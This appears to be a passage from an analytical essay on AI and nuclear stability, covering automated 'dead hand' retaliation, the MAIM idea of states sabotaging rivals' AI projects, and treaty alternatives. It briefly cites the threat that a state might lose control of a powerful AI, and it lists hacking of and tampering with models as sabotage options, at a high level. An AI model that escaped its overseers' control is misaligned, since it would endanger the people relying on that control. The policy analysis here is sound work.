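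They suggest that such a state might give more people the authority to launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It might also build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to cancel the launch. Suppose B has to cancel the launch once a day, and each day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the message doesn't get through. Over ten years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be about 3.6 per cent. Geist and Lohn explain that this is a hard choice because large, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack but the worst thing to have in a tense crisis.

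A third idea is less convincing. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set it off, which would cause a nuclear winter that no missile defence could stop. But exploding it in a desert or on bare rock would produce little of the smoke that causes nuclear winter, though it could still spread a lot of radioactive fallout.

Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities also leave out the most likely problems. AI could make B's leaders doubt that they can retaliate even when they can, or lead A to expect the damage of 15 warheads instead of 300. Geist and Lohn think doubt about retaliation at some level of conflict is enough to weaken stability. Goldstein and Salib do recognise that deterrence has limits even when it works. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk a nuclear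 war over it. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win more such wars without attacking other nuclear powers' own territory. They also call for far more sophisticated analysis than their own.

Horowitz's 2026 article returns to the link he and his colleagues drew in 2019 between a state's doubts about its ability to retaliate and risky automation. A state confident that it could retaliate can wait for better evidence before using AI in its nuclear forces, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may decide that an unreliable machine is better than no response.

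In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of an American attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction. A state that let a machine make such decisions would lose that kind of judgement. Keeping an officer in the role might not prevent this, because he could learn to trust the machine.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may be more tempted to automate than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the pattern. He also thinks authoritarian rulers may favour automation because they don't trust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them which matters more. He accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas, and that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. But if he is right, A's system could endanger A even if it never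 finds a submarine, because a rumour about it might lead B to automate its response.

### Attacking the AI project first

B could also try to stop A's AI project before it produced a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this. In their view, a rival's project threatens a state's survival because the rival might lose control of a very powerful AI or use it as a weapon. They expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage anyone from starting such a project, and they call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

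*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply of AI chips. If the threat of such attacks is credible, states may restrain themselves without anyone having to attack.

A simple game shows how likely sabotage must be to work before the threat of it deters a state from racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two states, A and B, a score of 3 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because a race is very dangerous. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that B will sabotage A if A races alone. The sabotage works with probability s, and if it works, A gets 1 instead of 4. A's average score from racing alone is then 4 − 3s. If s is above one third, this is less than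 the 3 that A gets when neither races, so A does better to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their scores only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little.

But A decides according to its own estimate of s. If A wrongly thinks its data centres are safe, it will race and B will attack. MAIM can therefore prevent a race only if A already believes that sabotage would work. A state can display its nuclear arsenal through tests and parades, but if it demonstrates a way into its rival's computers, it gives the rival a chance to close it.

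The precedents *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists are also acts of sabotage, not successful threats. They include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. A delay might matter more with AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so sabotage that delayed the United States by seven months would erase it. But China would have to keep sabotaging American projects, and Pimpale warns that sabotage is useful only before the leader has trained an AI good enough to secure its advantage.

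B would also struggle to know when to act. AI may improve through many small steps, none of which gives A a decisive advantage by itself, so B may never see a threat as unmistakable as missiles in flight. B could act too soon and attack a project that may have been harmless, or wait until it is too late. Destroying a data centre on a nuclear power's territory could also start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. B could risk such an attack only while A still feared B's nuclear retaliation, so B would have to act before A's system worked.

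A treaty might be safer than sabotage. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that might have undermined deterrence, and Pimpale suggests that a new treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading state would sign, since only its rival would gain. But he overlooks that A's cities would also be safer if B felt safe enough to do without a dead hand. Participants in the RAND workshops thought that AI itself would be hard to control but that states could monitor the sensors it needs. Such limits would slow visible construction but would not stop A from getting more out of the sensors it already had.
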